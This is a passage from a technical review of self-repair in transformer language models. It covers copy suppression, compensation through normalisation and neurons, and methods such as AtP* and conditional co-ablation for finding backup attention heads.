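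There is some evidence that dropping parts of a model during training does affect how well it works when parts are removed later. *Scheduled DropHead* (2020) compared English-to-German translation models trained with and without the random removal of whole attention heads. The models trained with it kept more of their translation quality when the experimenters later pruned heads. The DeepMind study lacks this controlled comparison, but removing whole heads is harsher than ordinary dropout, which zeroes scattered activations. The experiment also measured only translation quality, so it is unclear whether the surviving heads compensated or training had spread the work over more heads from the start.

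Arthur Conmy, one of Wang's co-authors, looked for compensation in GPT-Neo, a model about the same size as GPT-2 small but trained without dropout. In a comment on *a walkthrough of interpretability in the wild w authors*, Conmy reports the impression that compensation still occurs, but less. Conmy tested four heads in one layer on a sequence of ten random tokens repeated once. Ablating one of the heads, 6.1, made the model's predictions worse, while ablating the other three made them better. Once 6.1 was ablated, ablating the other three made the predictions worse. Heads in the same layer cannot respond to one another, so Conmy guessed that later parts of the model were using the three heads' outputs differently. GPT-Neo differs from GPT-2 in ways other than dropout, so the comparison is only suggestive.

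A more recent result raises the possibility that dropout reduces one form of compensation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the outputs of neighbouring layers on about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the average for neighbouring layers was around −0.2, so each layer partly reversed what the previous one had written. When they removed a layer's output from the next layer's input, the next layer's output could switch from opposing the missing vector to reinforcing it.

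The two families without this pattern were GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout after the attention and MLP parts of each layer may be responsible, though they did not test this. If they are right, dropout discourages neighbouring layers from opposing each other, and a model trained without it would have more opposition that could weaken after an ablation. GPT-2 still has some opposing components, and the negative name movers in GPT-2 small are a clear example. Dropout could plausibly encourage backups while discouraging opposing components, and a single figure for compensation would then hide both effects.

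Because dropout was no longer enough to explain the compensation, it looked to McGrath and colleagues like a waste of parameters. They conjectured that training itself occasionally breaks components, an idea they called natural dropout, but they had no evidence for it.

### One model, one kind of prompt and whole layers

The measurements come from a single model, and later studies only partly extend them to others. Patrawala and colleagues found opposition between layers in several other model families, but they measured the direction of whole output vectors, which need not affect the predicted token's score. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* reports similar compensation in an image model that combines attention with another type of layer. In that study, random changes of the same size as the ablation were not enough to cause the compensation, which depended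 on what the removed block computed.

The prompts were all short factual statements, and the measurements covered only the last token of each. McGrath and colleagues listed as open questions how often the hydra effect occurs across the rest of the training data and whether text length matters. Their measure also cannot separate knowledge of a fact from knowledge of the type of answer. A layer that raises the scores of all sports raises "baseball" relative to the average token, even if it contributes nothing specific to Honus Wagner. The replacement outputs came from other prompts in the collection, many presumably not about sport, so an ablation could remove the general category along with the particular fact. Some of the recovered score may therefore come from later layers raising the scores of sports in general.

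Measuring whole layers leaves a more basic ambiguity, because an attention layer's direct effect is the sum of what its heads add. That sum can rise because one head starts to support the answer or because another stops opposing it. Layer 10 of GPT-2 small contains heads of both kinds: four backup name movers, and the negative name mover 10.7, whose opposition disappeared after the knockout. If only the layer's total effect were measured, their combined change would look like a single component taking over. The same could be true of attention layer 20 in the DeepMind model. McGrath and colleagues did not examine its individual heads or determine what they were responding to.

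## How later parts compensate, 2023 to 2024

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) worked out what a single compensating head responds to. They studied GPT-2 small's head 10.7, which Wang and colleagues had called a negative name mover because it lowers the score of "Mary" even when "Mary" is the right answer. They found that on OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training data, the head follows a general rule that usually improves the model's predictions.

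### Copy suppression

When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, head 10.7 attends back to that word and lowers its score. For example, given "All's fair in love and", the layers before 10.7 predict "love". The head lowers the score of "love", which leaves "war" ahead. Without the head, the model predicts "love".

In the sentence about Mary and John, the name movers predict "Mary", so the head lowers the score of "Mary" by the same rule. The rule requires no information about the task. On repeated sequences of random tokens, the head likewise lowers the score of the token that would continue the repetition.

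McDougall and colleagues measured how often this happens in the 5 per cent of predictions where ablating the head did the most harm, which accounted for half of the head's total benefit to the model. In 80 per cent of the cases they sampled, a word from earlier in the text was among the model's ten most likely predictions just before the head, among the two words the head attended to most, and among the ten whose scores it lowered most.

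McDougall and colleagues also found evidence for this rule in the head's weights alone, without using any text. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated how the head would change the scores of all tokens if it attended only to that one. For 84.7 per cent of tokens, the token's own score was among the ten that fell most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the".

McDougall and colleagues then calculated where the head would attend if the residual stream contained a strong prediction of one token. The head attended most to the predicted token in 95.7 per cent of cases. The match was much less reliable when they replaced the prediction with the token's input representation. This counts against the explanation that the head simply matches similar vectors, which would be possible because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to encode input tokens and to compute the final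 scores.

### What the 76.9 per cent measures

McDougall and colleagues measured how much of the head's effect the rule covers by building a reduced version of the head that could do little besides follow the rule. At each position, it kept only what the head took from the 5 per cent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced the rest with averages. Of what it kept, it used only the part that lowered the score of the token it came from.

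They compared the predictions of the modified model with the original ones using KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Write *K*<sub>reduced</sub> for the average divergence with the reduced head and *K*<sub>ablated</sub> for the average divergence when the head's direct effect is mean-ablated. Then

$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{K_{\text{reduced}}}{K_{\text{ablated}}} = 76.9\%$$

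Reducing the head therefore changed the predictions less than a quarter as much as ablating it did. The match was closer, at 88.1 per cent, for the 1 per cent of predictions where the head mattered most.

On other measures, the reduced head reproduced 82 per cent of the average effect on the model's prediction error, but only 45 per cent when errors in either direction were counted on each token. The same reduction also preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, so the 76.9 per cent should be compared with a baseline well above zero, although 10.7 scored highest.

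In a stricter test, McDougall and colleagues computed the head's attention using only the direction in the residual stream that represents the predicted token. This recovered 25 per cent of the head's effect, or 61 per cent after they included related words and fitted a correction for every token. The head's attention evidently depends on some other signal as well. *All's Fair in Love and Love*, a companion post by McDougall, Conmy and Rushing, calls this gap in the explanation the project's main limitation.

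### What happens when the copier is deleted

Copy suppression leads to self-repair because the head has less to suppress once the copying stops. If an experimenter deletes the name movers, the residual stream contains a weaker prediction of "Mary". Head 10.7 then attends less to "Mary" and lowers that name's score by less, which makes the repair a case of anti-erasure.

McDougall and colleagues checked this by changing only the input that the negative heads receive from the name movers. They replaced it with the corresponding input from sentences with three unrelated names. Head 10.7 had attended mainly to "Mary", but its attention to the two names now differed by only 0.08. For the other negative head, 11.10, the difference was almost zero. A head that lowers the logits of both names equally has no effect on the logit difference. This explains most of the weakened suppression that Wang and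 colleagues saw, but not why 10.7 came to favour the right answer.

To compare the negative heads with the backups, McDougall and colleagues measured each later head's contribution to the logit difference before and after ablating the name movers. If *x*<sub>*c*</sub> and *y*<sub>*c*</sub> are the two values for head *c*, its share of the repair is

$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

The two negative heads had a combined share of 39 per cent. In the replication by Gong and colleagues, the heads other than the name movers gained a total of 2.27, of which 1.16 came from outside the eight known backups. If the 39 per cent share held there too, the two negative heads would account for about 0.9 of that 1.16. This is only a rough check, because the experiments used different ablations and sentences, but it suggests that most of the unexplained gain came from the negative heads.

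### How backup heads respond

The backup heads contribute to repair differently from the negative heads. When a name mover copies a name, the negative heads attend to that name more and the backup heads attend to it less. McDougall and colleagues found this by combining the weights that determine what the name movers write with the weights that determine where later heads attend, and testing the result on 141 names.

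| Head type | Response when name movers copy "Mary" | Effect of attending to "Mary" | Change once the name movers are gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Attends to "Mary" more | Lowers her score | Attends less, so lowers it less |
| Backup | Attends to "Mary" less | Raises her score | Attends more, so raises it more |

Both changes help the right answer. In both cases the name movers' output was already influencing where the head attended, so neither kind of head has to detect that anything is missing. Unlike the other kind, the backups add little while the name movers are working, which makes them hard to spot in the intact model. Gong and colleagues found that deleting heads from that model one at a time barely separates the known backups from the rest.

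What the backups respond to is less clear. McDougall and colleagues split the name movers' output into the part that directly raises the score of "Mary" and the remainder. Removing the first part made little difference to most of the backups, so they must respond mainly to something in the remainder that nobody had identified. The remainder also mattered slightly more than the "Mary" part for the attention of negative head 10.7. The explanation that heads react to the current prediction is therefore incomplete for the negative heads and mostly wrong for the backups.

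Copy suppression can also produce something that looks like a backup. Once head 10.7 has suppressed a word, the model no longer predicts it strongly, so head 11.10 suppresses it less. Ablating 10.7 leaves the prediction strong, and 11.10 suppresses it more. Head 11.10 therefore looks like a counterweight when the copier is ablated, because it suppresses less, and like a backup when 10.7 is ablated, though it follows the same rule in both cases.

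### Suppression in other models

Evidence for copy suppression is weaker outside GPT-2 small. In GPT-2 medium, the two heads that stood out most on the attention test were among the three that most strongly opposed the right answer on the indirect object task. McDougall and colleagues also found weaker cases in the Pythia models, which were trained without dropout. According to *All's Fair in Love and Love*, no head in larger models fitted the description of copy suppression as cleanly as head 10.7 in GPT-2 small.

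McDougall and colleagues offered three speculative reasons why training produces such heads. The heads might keep the model from being overconfident, as Wang and colleagues had guessed. Consistent with this, removing head 10.7's direct effect changes GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. The heads might also correct earlier heads that copy words indiscriminately, or offset a tendency to repeat the current token that arises when a model uses one matrix for both input and output. The last reason cannot apply to the Pythia models, which use separate matrices.

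*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) gives some support to the second theory. It tested Pythia models on the indirect object task at different points in training. After 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, the 160-million-parameter model preferred the correct name only 32 per cent of the time, because some heads were already copying the repeated name. The head that later suppresses the repeated name was giving it less than 1 per cent of its attention. In models of three sizes, transplanting the corresponding head's final weights into the early model produced 35 to 68 per cent of the improvement that the rest of training would bring. Copying came first, as the second theory predicts, but the order alone does not show that copying caused the suppression. The suppressing head also lowers the score of the repeated name, "John", whereas head 10.7 lowers that of the correct name,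 "Mary".

### A million tokens of ordinary text

Everything known about self-repair by the end of 2023 came from narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda looked for it in ordinary text by ablating individual heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of The Pile, the collection that the model was trained on. They used resample ablation and measured the score of the word that actually came next, relative to the average score over the vocabulary. With ΔD for the change in the ablated head's own direct effect, they defined

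$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta D$$

A negative result for a helpful head means later components did worse without it. Rushing and Nanda call this breakage and do not count it as repair.

Rushing and Nanda removed attention heads one at a time and found that, for many heads, later components made up for part of the loss on average. They found this in several Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama-7B, although they tested some models on fewer tokens. Since most heads contribute much on only a few tokens, they also measured each head on the 2 per cent of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Later components still compensated for many heads in the later layers, but the amount varied from head to head.

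Averaging hides even more variation between tokens. Heads 20.6 and 22.11 in Pythia-410M showed clear repair on average, but on individual tokens the repair ranged from almost none to more than the head had contributed. When it exceeded the head's contribution, ablating a helpful head raised the score of the correct token. Head 20.14 in the same model showed no clear relationship between its direct effect on a token and the damage from ablating it.

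Ablating single heads gave results as untidy as ablating whole layers. Rushing and Nanda had thought that McGrath and colleagues might have found only a weak relationship because ablating a whole layer is a drastic change.

### Repair by the final normalisation

Some of the heads that showed repair were in the last layer of Pythia-1B. In Pythia models, a layer's attention heads and MLP work in parallel on the same input, so no head or MLP comes after the last layer's heads. Only the final normalisation, which many researchers treat as fixed, could respond.

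Write *r* for the final residual stream, *w* for the direction that favours the right token, and σ for the normalising number, so that the score is *r*·*w*/σ. Ablating a head in the last layer changes its output by Δ*h* and the normalising number to σ′. The new score is

$$\text{logit}' = \frac{(r+\Delta h)\cdot w}{\sigma'} = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,(\text{logit} + \Delta D)$$

where ΔD = Δ*h*·*w*/σ is the change in the head's direct effect, measured with the original σ. Subtracting the old score gives the formula in Rushing and Nanda:

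$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}-1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta D$$

The first term rescales the original score, and the second rescales the drop caused by replacing the head's output. Suppose the score is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, the replacement contributes nothing, and σ/σ′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 10 = 0.20 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so the rescaling recovers 0.19 without any head or neuron changing its output.

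Such a small change in σ can repair more than a third of the loss because it acts on everything that remains. Subtracting ΔD from both sides of the formula gives

$$\text{self-repair} = \Big(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}-1\Big)(\text{logit}+\Delta D)$$

which in the example is 2 per cent of 9.5. If σ fell by 5 per cent, the new score would be 9.5/0.95 = 10 and the repair would be complete. Any larger fall would raise the score above its original value. Rushing and Nanda report that zero-ablating a head in the last layer can shrink the residual stream by around 5 per cent, so overshooting is a realistic possibility.

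They suggest that the stream shrinks because when one head strongly raises the score of the right word, other components usually raise it too, so the head's output points partly in the same direction as the rest of the stream. Removing that output makes the stream shorter, and a replacement taken from unrelated text seldom points the same way. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, resample ablation reduced σ about 91 per cent of the time.

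Normalisation multiplies all the scores by the same factor, so this kind of repair cannot change their order. The score for a single token does not reveal this limit. If deleting a head leaves "Paris" ahead of "Rome", normalisation only widens the lead of "Paris". It can restore a model's confidence in its answer but cannot recover information that the deleted head supplied.

### How much normalisation repairs

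Rushing and Nanda estimated how much of the repair came from normalisation by adding up the changes in all the later heads and MLP layers and attributing the rest to σ. On the tokens where each head contributed most, the part attributed to σ was around 30 per cent of the head's direct effect, averaged across many layers and models. They present this figure only as a sign that the mechanism matters, because it depends heavily on how they processed the data.

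Because some tokens gave extreme percentages, the paper limits each value to between 0 and 100 before averaging. An average of 30 per cent could mean that normalisation usually repairs about 30 per cent of a head's contribution, or that it repairs all of it on three tokens in ten and none on the others. In places, the paper also describes the figure as 30 per cent of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. If later changes made up for 60 per cent of a head's contribution, 30 per cent of the contribution would be half of the repair.

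Later measurements of the effect differ. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* attributes at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation it audited to normalisation, in a task where models judge statements true or false. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) calculated each head's direct effect in GPT-2 small twice, once with σ held fixed and once with σ recalculated after subtracting the head's output. Across all heads, the two results differed by an average of 49 per cent of the recalculated effect. This gap is the normalisation's response to deleting a head while everything else stays frozen. It does not estimate repair, because it includes changes that worsened the loss as well as those that repaired it, but it shows how much holding σ fixed can distort the measured direct effect.

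Baroni and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 models to work with a constant in place of σ. The gap disappeared, though prediction error rose slightly. The final normalisation in these models cannot repair anything, so ablating their attention heads would show how much compensation comes from other components.

### Neurons that erase less

McGrath and colleagues found whole MLP layers that lowered a token's score less after an ablation than before it. Rushing and Nanda looked inside such layers for the neurons responsible. They ablated head 10.11, which feeds into the final MLP layer of Pythia-160M, and selected the 2 per cent of tokens on which that layer repaired the most. For each token, they picked the neuron whose contribution had risen most.

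In the intact model, the neuron that changed most after the ablation had usually been lowering the right word's score. After the ablation, it lowered the score less. The layer as a whole nearly always raised the score, so measuring only the layer would have shown a helpful component becoming more helpful and missed that the largest single change was a weaker negative effect from one neuron.

Rushing and Nanda repeated the measurement for one head in each of four models, this time using the tokens where the head contributed most. A few neurons often accounted for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, where the final MLP layer has 11,008 neurons, a single neuron made up for at least 10 per cent of the head's contribution on more than 40 per cent of these tokens. In the two Pythia models and GPT-2 small, the top neurons were mostly ones that had been lowering the right word's score. In Llama-7B,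 on average, this was true only of the top neuron.

These figures make the process look simpler than it is, because sorting thousands of neurons by how much they repaired will always put some large values at the top. The top few neurons' contributions could add up to more than the whole layer's repair, with negative contributions from other neurons cancelling the excess. About 60 per cent of the layer's neurons hardly changed, while the other 40 per cent mostly changed by small amounts that added up to a substantial total. The neurons that repaired most also varied from token to token. When Rushing and Nanda listed the top ten for each token in Pythia-160M, no neuron appeared on more than 16 per cent of the lists.

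*Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) suggests that erasure may be spread much more widely in newer models. It examines gated MLPs, which Llama and most other recent models use. Each neuron in a gated MLP multiplies two readings of the residual stream, one of which acts as a gate. A closed gate is supposed to block the neuron's output, but the usual activation functions dip slightly below zero, so it lets through a small negative multiple of the other reading. If the neuron's output weights point the same way as its input weights, the neuron then subtracts a little of what it reads.

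Between 62 and 83 per cent of gates are closed at any given token, so the small subtractions add up. To estimate the total, Dam and Gopalakrishnan added a small vector in a random direction to the MLP's input at each token. Averaged over directions, the gated MLPs cancelled 15 to 46 per cent of what was added, although they amplified some directions. Dam and Gopalakrishnan also deleted the previous layer's output from the MLP's input and measured how much less the MLP's output then opposed it. This second test measures anti-erasure, but along a direction in the residual stream instead of in a token's score.

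Patrawala and colleagues had interpreted the opposition between neighbouring layers as each layer rejecting unsuitable outputs from the one before. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found no such selectivity, since MLPs opposed the previous layer's output at the same token less strongly than its output at a different token. They also retrained Qwen2.5-0.5B while gradually removing the negative dip from its gates. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers rose from −0.18 to +0.02, but stayed at −0.17 in a copy with the same extra training and unchanged gates. Some anti-erasure in gated models may therefore come from the shape of the activation function rather than from neurons dedicated to opposing particular answers. GPT-2 and Pythia have no such gates, so this cannot explain the neurons that Rushing and Nanda found in those models.

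### Why one mechanism seemed unlikely

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation and follows no simple rule. They had found it in dissimilar parts of the network, and the amount varied unpredictably even for one head. Normalisation and anti-erasure did not fully explain it. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* later argued that one law covers most of what they saw.

They first assumed that training had selected for self-repair. Normalisation made them doubt this, since it would produce repair even in a model that had never been trained to withstand damage. They warn that other cases may be by-products too. An ablation can create a combination of internal values that no real input would produce, and training gives no reason to expect sensible behaviour there. They also discuss iterative inference, the idea that each layer improves on the current guess, as a possible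 reason for some repair.

### How the ablation affects the result

Zero ablation changes the length of the residual stream most, so it is the most likely to create repair through normalisation. Ablating one Pythia-160M head lowered σ 91 per cent of the time with resample ablation, 99 per cent with mean ablation and 100 per cent with zero ablation. For another head in that model's last layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the score of the right word even though the head had been supporting it. Only normalisation could have caused this. Some heads in GPT-2 small showed similar changes in σ under all three methods, so the choice of method does not always matter.

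Zero ablation can therefore make a component look less important than it is, and it can also cause extra damage by giving later layers unfamiliar inputs. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding it, or holding σ fixed during the ablation. Holding σ fixed removes one source of repair from the measurement, but the result is no longer the full effect of deleting the head from the working model.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes replacing a component's output with the constant that gives the model the lowest average error. The measured damage therefore can't exceed that from zero, mean or resample ablation, and any extra damage under those methods comes from the replacement they use. This gives a better estimate of how much the model needs the information a component carries, but it does not prevent self-repair, because later components still recompute their outputs from the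 altered residual stream.

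## How to find backups that look idle, 2024 to 2026

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by deleting all three name movers at once, which they could do because they already knew which heads copied the name. Automated methods for finding circuits usually test one component at a time, which can miss backups.

Suppose heads A and B form an OR gate, like the two circuits in Wang and colleagues' completeness example. A later layer adds 4 to the score for "Rome" if either head supplies the answer. Deleting both heads lowers the score by 4, but deleting either one alone doesn't change it, so someone who deleted each head separately would conclude that neither does anything.

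An interaction term measures how far the joint loss departs from the sum of the separate losses. If *L* is the fall in the score after a deletion, then

$$I(A,B) = L(A,B) - L(A) - L(B)$$

which is 4 − 0 − 0 = 4 for the OR gate. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, contrast OR gates with AND gates, which need both inputs, and with what they call ADDER gates, which sum their inputs.

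| Gate | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| AND | 4 | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| ADDER | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

A positive interaction means each head matters more when the other is deleted, but it does not prove either one is a backup. In the earlier example, a head adds 2.0 and a counterweight adds −1.4. Deleting the head lowers the score by 0.6, deleting the counterweight raises it by 1.4, and deleting both lowers it by 0.6, so the interaction is 0.6 − 0.6 + 1.4 = 1.4. The interaction is also 1.4 if the second component is instead a backup whose contribution rises from 0.1 to 1.5.

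### Interactions among the name movers and their backups

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured interactions in GPT-2 small with 1,000 pairs of sentences. One sentence in each pair was an ordinary indirect object prompt and the other had three unrelated names. Inserting name mover 9.9's output from the ordinary sentence into the run on the other one raised the logit difference by 2.58. The opposite swap, which removed the head's normal output from the ordinary run, lowered it by only 0.29. Among the 144 heads, 9.9 ranks 1st on the insertion test but 12th on the removal test, which is the usual one. The four backups that most resemble name movers rank between 4th and 12th on the insertion test and between 15th and 128th on the removal test.

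Three of those four (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) did not respond to the loss of the name movers. Their effects stayed about the same, and their interactions with the group were 0.02 at most. On this evidence they are closer to spare copies. Other heads on Wang and colleagues' list did respond, so the label "backup name mover" evidently covers heads that behave in several different ways. The effect of 10.2 grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and those of 10.6 and 11.9 grew by 0.10 and 0.07. The biggest change was in 11.2, which had been working against the right answer. It went from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24.

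Finding backup heads by testing every combination is impractical. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three, and testing only the pairs would miss some backups. If any one of three heads can compensate for the loss of the other two, deleting just two will not reveal the redundancy.

### What automated searches miss

Chen and colleagues worked out how common search methods handle an OR gate, where either of two connections, A or B, is enough. A greedy search tests connections one at a time and removes any that seem to make no difference. If it tests A first, it removes A because B still works. B is now essential, so the search keeps it. Testing B first would leave A instead, so the resulting circuit depends on the order of the search.

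Gradient-based methods miss both inputs. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when a component changes by a tiny amount. Suppose A and B are both 1, and the later layer adds them but caps the total at 1. The sum is 2, well above the cap, so a small change to either one has no effect on the output, and both gradients are zero.

Chen and colleagues address this by running the test in both directions. The reverse test starts from a run on an altered input and restores one normal activation at a time. Restoring either A or B switches on an OR gate, so this test finds both, but it misses AND gates. The method therefore classes connections found only by the reverse test as OR, those found only by the usual test as AND, and those found by both as ADDER. In GPT-2 small, the OR gates almost always joined heads that did the same job. Repeated searches also agreed more closely when they used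 both directions. The classification assumes that the two tests should find the same number of connections, and it mislabels ADDER connections if that assumption is badly wrong.

The reverse test works better for spare copies than for backups because it inserts the output that a head produces in a normal run, when a backup contributes little. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' figures for head 10.2 imply that restoring it alone adds about 0.12 to the logit difference, compared with the 0.31 it contributes after the name movers are removed.

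### AtP\* and effects that cancel

Deleting components one at a time is also expensive, because each deletion needs its own run of the model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. Attribution patching replaces all those runs with two ordinary passes through the model and one backward pass, which computes the slope for every component at once. The estimated effect of swapping a component's output *n* for its value on another prompt is

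$$\hat{I}(n) = (n_{\text{other}} - n_{\text{original}})\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}$$

where 𝓛 is the measure of the model's behaviour. In other words, it multiplies the change in the component by the slope at the component's original value.

This estimate is inaccurate where the response is not linear. Kramár and colleagues found two common ways it misses important components, one of which involves attention. If a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, small changes to its query make almost no difference, so the slope is close to zero even though a large change could redirect the head entirely. Their improved version, AtP\*, recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses slopes only for the later computation.

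The other problem resembles self-repair. Suppose that swapping a head's output directly lowers a score by 2.0 and that later layers restore 1.9, so the true fall is 0.1. If the estimate of the later response is 5 per cent too high, at 1.995, the estimated fall is 0.005, a twentieth of the true value. AtP\* guards against this by running the backward pass once per layer, blocking the slopes through that layer each time, and averaging the sizes of the results. If a single layer of a 12-layer model did all the restoring, blocking it would expose the full 2.0, and the average would be about 0.19, which is large enough to notice.

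AtP\* still aims to reproduce the results of single deletions, and Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that those results can understate a component's importance when later components compensate for its loss. Blocking a layer may expose a head whose loss other heads would cover, but it is not designed to find those other heads. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) is not designed to find them either. It flags unreliable estimates and corrects them with a second-order term that accounts for the curvature of the response, but even a perfect estimate of the effect of deleting A alone from an OR gate would be zero.

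### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues ask which heads start to matter after a particular set of other heads has gone. The researcher supplies that set, called the primary set. For the indirect object task it consists of the three name movers, which leaves 141 candidates. Their method, conditional co-ablation, has five steps:

1. Run the intact model and record the scores of all tokens in the vocabulary.
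2. Delete each candidate *u* on its own and record the change in the scores, δ<sub>*u*</sub>.
3. Delete the whole primary set *S* and record the scores again.
4. Delete each candidate along with the primary set, and record the further change that this causes, δ<sub>*u*|*S*</sub>.
5. Measure the size of both changes and subtract the first from the second.

The result is the candidate's growth:

$$\text{growth}(u) = E(\delta_{u|S}) - E(\delta_u), \qquad E(v) = \sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2$$

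Here *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability that the intact model gives token *i*, *v*<sub>*i*</sub> is the change in that token's score, and *v̄* is the average change weighted by those probabilities. Gong and colleagues average *E* over 96 prompts. A deletion that changes every score by the same amount has a size of zero, and changes to the scores of likely tokens count most.

If "Rome" and "Paris" were the only possible tokens and equally likely, *E* would be a quarter of the squared change in the logit difference. The table applies this to three components that might accompany a head adding 2.0.

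| Other component | Loss from deleting it, head intact | Loss from deleting it, head gone | Interaction | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare copy | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup head | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 |
| Counterweight | −1.4 | 0 | 1.4 | −0.49 |

Unlike the interaction term, growth distinguishes the backup from the counterweight. Deleting a counterweight makes less difference once it has nothing to oppose, so its growth is negative. Real heads can be harder to classify. Head 10.7, for example, opposes the right answer in the intact model and supports it after the knockout, so the sign of its growth depends on which effect is larger.

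Gong and colleagues also prove that the change in a candidate's effect, δ<sub>*u*|*S*</sub> − δ<sub>*u*</sub>, equals the sum of all interactions that involve the candidate and at least one member of the primary set. With three name movers, each candidate has seven such interactions: three pairs, three groups of three and one group of four. The method measures only their total, so interactions of opposite sign can cancel. It needs 283 sets of deletions for all 141 candidates. Measuring the pairs separately would take 567 and miss the interactions in larger groups. On one graphics processor, the procedure took about six seconds for GPT-2 small and six minutes for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B.

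### A backup that matches an irrelevant head

The method deletes the primary set because measurements of the intact model may not contain the necessary information. Gong and colleagues prove this with a small example. Let *q* be 1 while the primary set is present and 0 after its deletion. A backup *b* and an irrelevant component *n* both have an activation of 1, and the model's scores are

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \big[q + (1-q)\,a_b\big]\,w$$

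where *a*<sub>*b*</sub> is the backup's activation and *w* is the set of score changes that produces the right answer. The irrelevant component's activation does not appear in the formula at all.

In the intact model *q* is 1, so the bracket equals 1 whatever the backup does. Deleting either *b* or *n* changes nothing, and both have zero slope. Any method that relies only on each component's activation, slope and single-deletion effect must therefore treat the two alike. Once the primary set is removed, *q* is 0 and the bracket equals *a*<sub>*b*</sub>. Deleting *b* then removes the answer, while deleting *n* still changes nothing.

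The proof shows only that measurements on the intact model can miss a backup. It assumes the backup is perfectly dormant, and researchers dispute whether real backups are dormant at all. In GPT-2 small, the eight known backups already contributed a little before the knockout.

### How well it found the known backups

Gong and colleagues tested their ranking against Wang and colleagues' eight backups using ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average and a perfect one scores 1. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941, which means it ordered about 1,001 of the 1,064 possible pairs correctly. The best method for estimating each head's importance in the intact model, the layer-blocking part of AtP\*, scored 0.665.

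The figure looks less impressive at the top of the list, where a researcher would start. Only four of the first eight heads were known backups, and about six of the first 20. Heads other than the known backups also compensate, so the remaining four of the first eight were not necessarily mistakes.

Most of the improvement came from comparing the model before and after the deletion. Ranking heads only by their effect after the name movers were deleted scored 0.758. Gong and colleagues also applied AtP\*'s layer-blocking method before and after the deletion and subtracted one result from the other. This scored 0.938, almost as high as their own measure.

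The ranking also depended on which heads they removed. From 5,000 random groups of three heads, they picked the ones most similar to the name movers in depth, damage caused and change to the model's output. Removing these groups instead gave scores of about 0.40, worse than chance. Normalisation did not create the result either. GPT-2 small rescales the residual stream before each attention and MLP layer and again at the end, and holding all of these scaling factors at their normal values raised the score to 0.983.

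Two simple measurements of the intact model did nearly as well or better. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output tracked that of the name movers scored 0.93, and ranking them by their attention to the indirect object's name scored 0.96. The backups were therefore quite easy to find by their resemblance to the name movers, even though they were hard to find by their effects. But the attention ranking requires knowing what name movers do, and neither measurement shows that a head compensates. A third ranking, by how much each head's direct contribution changed after the knockout, scored 0.971. Its top eight repeatedly included head 10.7, because it counts weaker opposition the same as stronger support.

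To check that the selected heads compensated, Gong and colleagues deleted the name movers and held other heads at their normal outputs so that they could not respond. Holding the method's top eight heads fixed lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90. Holding the eight known backups fixed lowered it by 0.57, about half the 1.11 by which their direct contributions had risen, presumably because other heads adjusted in turn.

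They also used the method to complete a circuit. They deleted the name movers from both the full model and an incomplete version of the circuit, then compared how much each one lost. The gap was 0.47. Adding the method's top eight heads to the circuit reduced the gap to 0.24, while adding eight random heads gave a gap of 0.50. Adding the heads with the largest effects after the knockout reduced it further, to 0.18, even though that ranking was much worse at finding the known backups. A small gap therefore does not show that a researcher has added the right heads.

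### Other models and the problem of labels

No other model has a published list of backups to test against, so Gong and colleagues gave repeated sequences of random tokens to eight models, from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B. In each model, they treated the four strongest induction heads as the primary set and used the method to choose ten more. Deleting all 14 did between 1.9 and 22 times as much damage as deleting the four primary heads plus ten random ones.

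This shows that the method picks heads that matter, but not that it finds backups better than other methods do. AtP\*'s layer-blocking method did slightly better on average, with a factor of 6.9 against 6.7. The test also counts any head that helps with the task as a success, even a spare copy that never responds to a deletion. A more direct test, across four kinds of primary set in GPT-2 small, compared growth with the amount of repair each head carried out. The rank correlation averaged 0.12, where 1 would be perfect agreement, so growth predicts repair only weakly outside the case with known backups.

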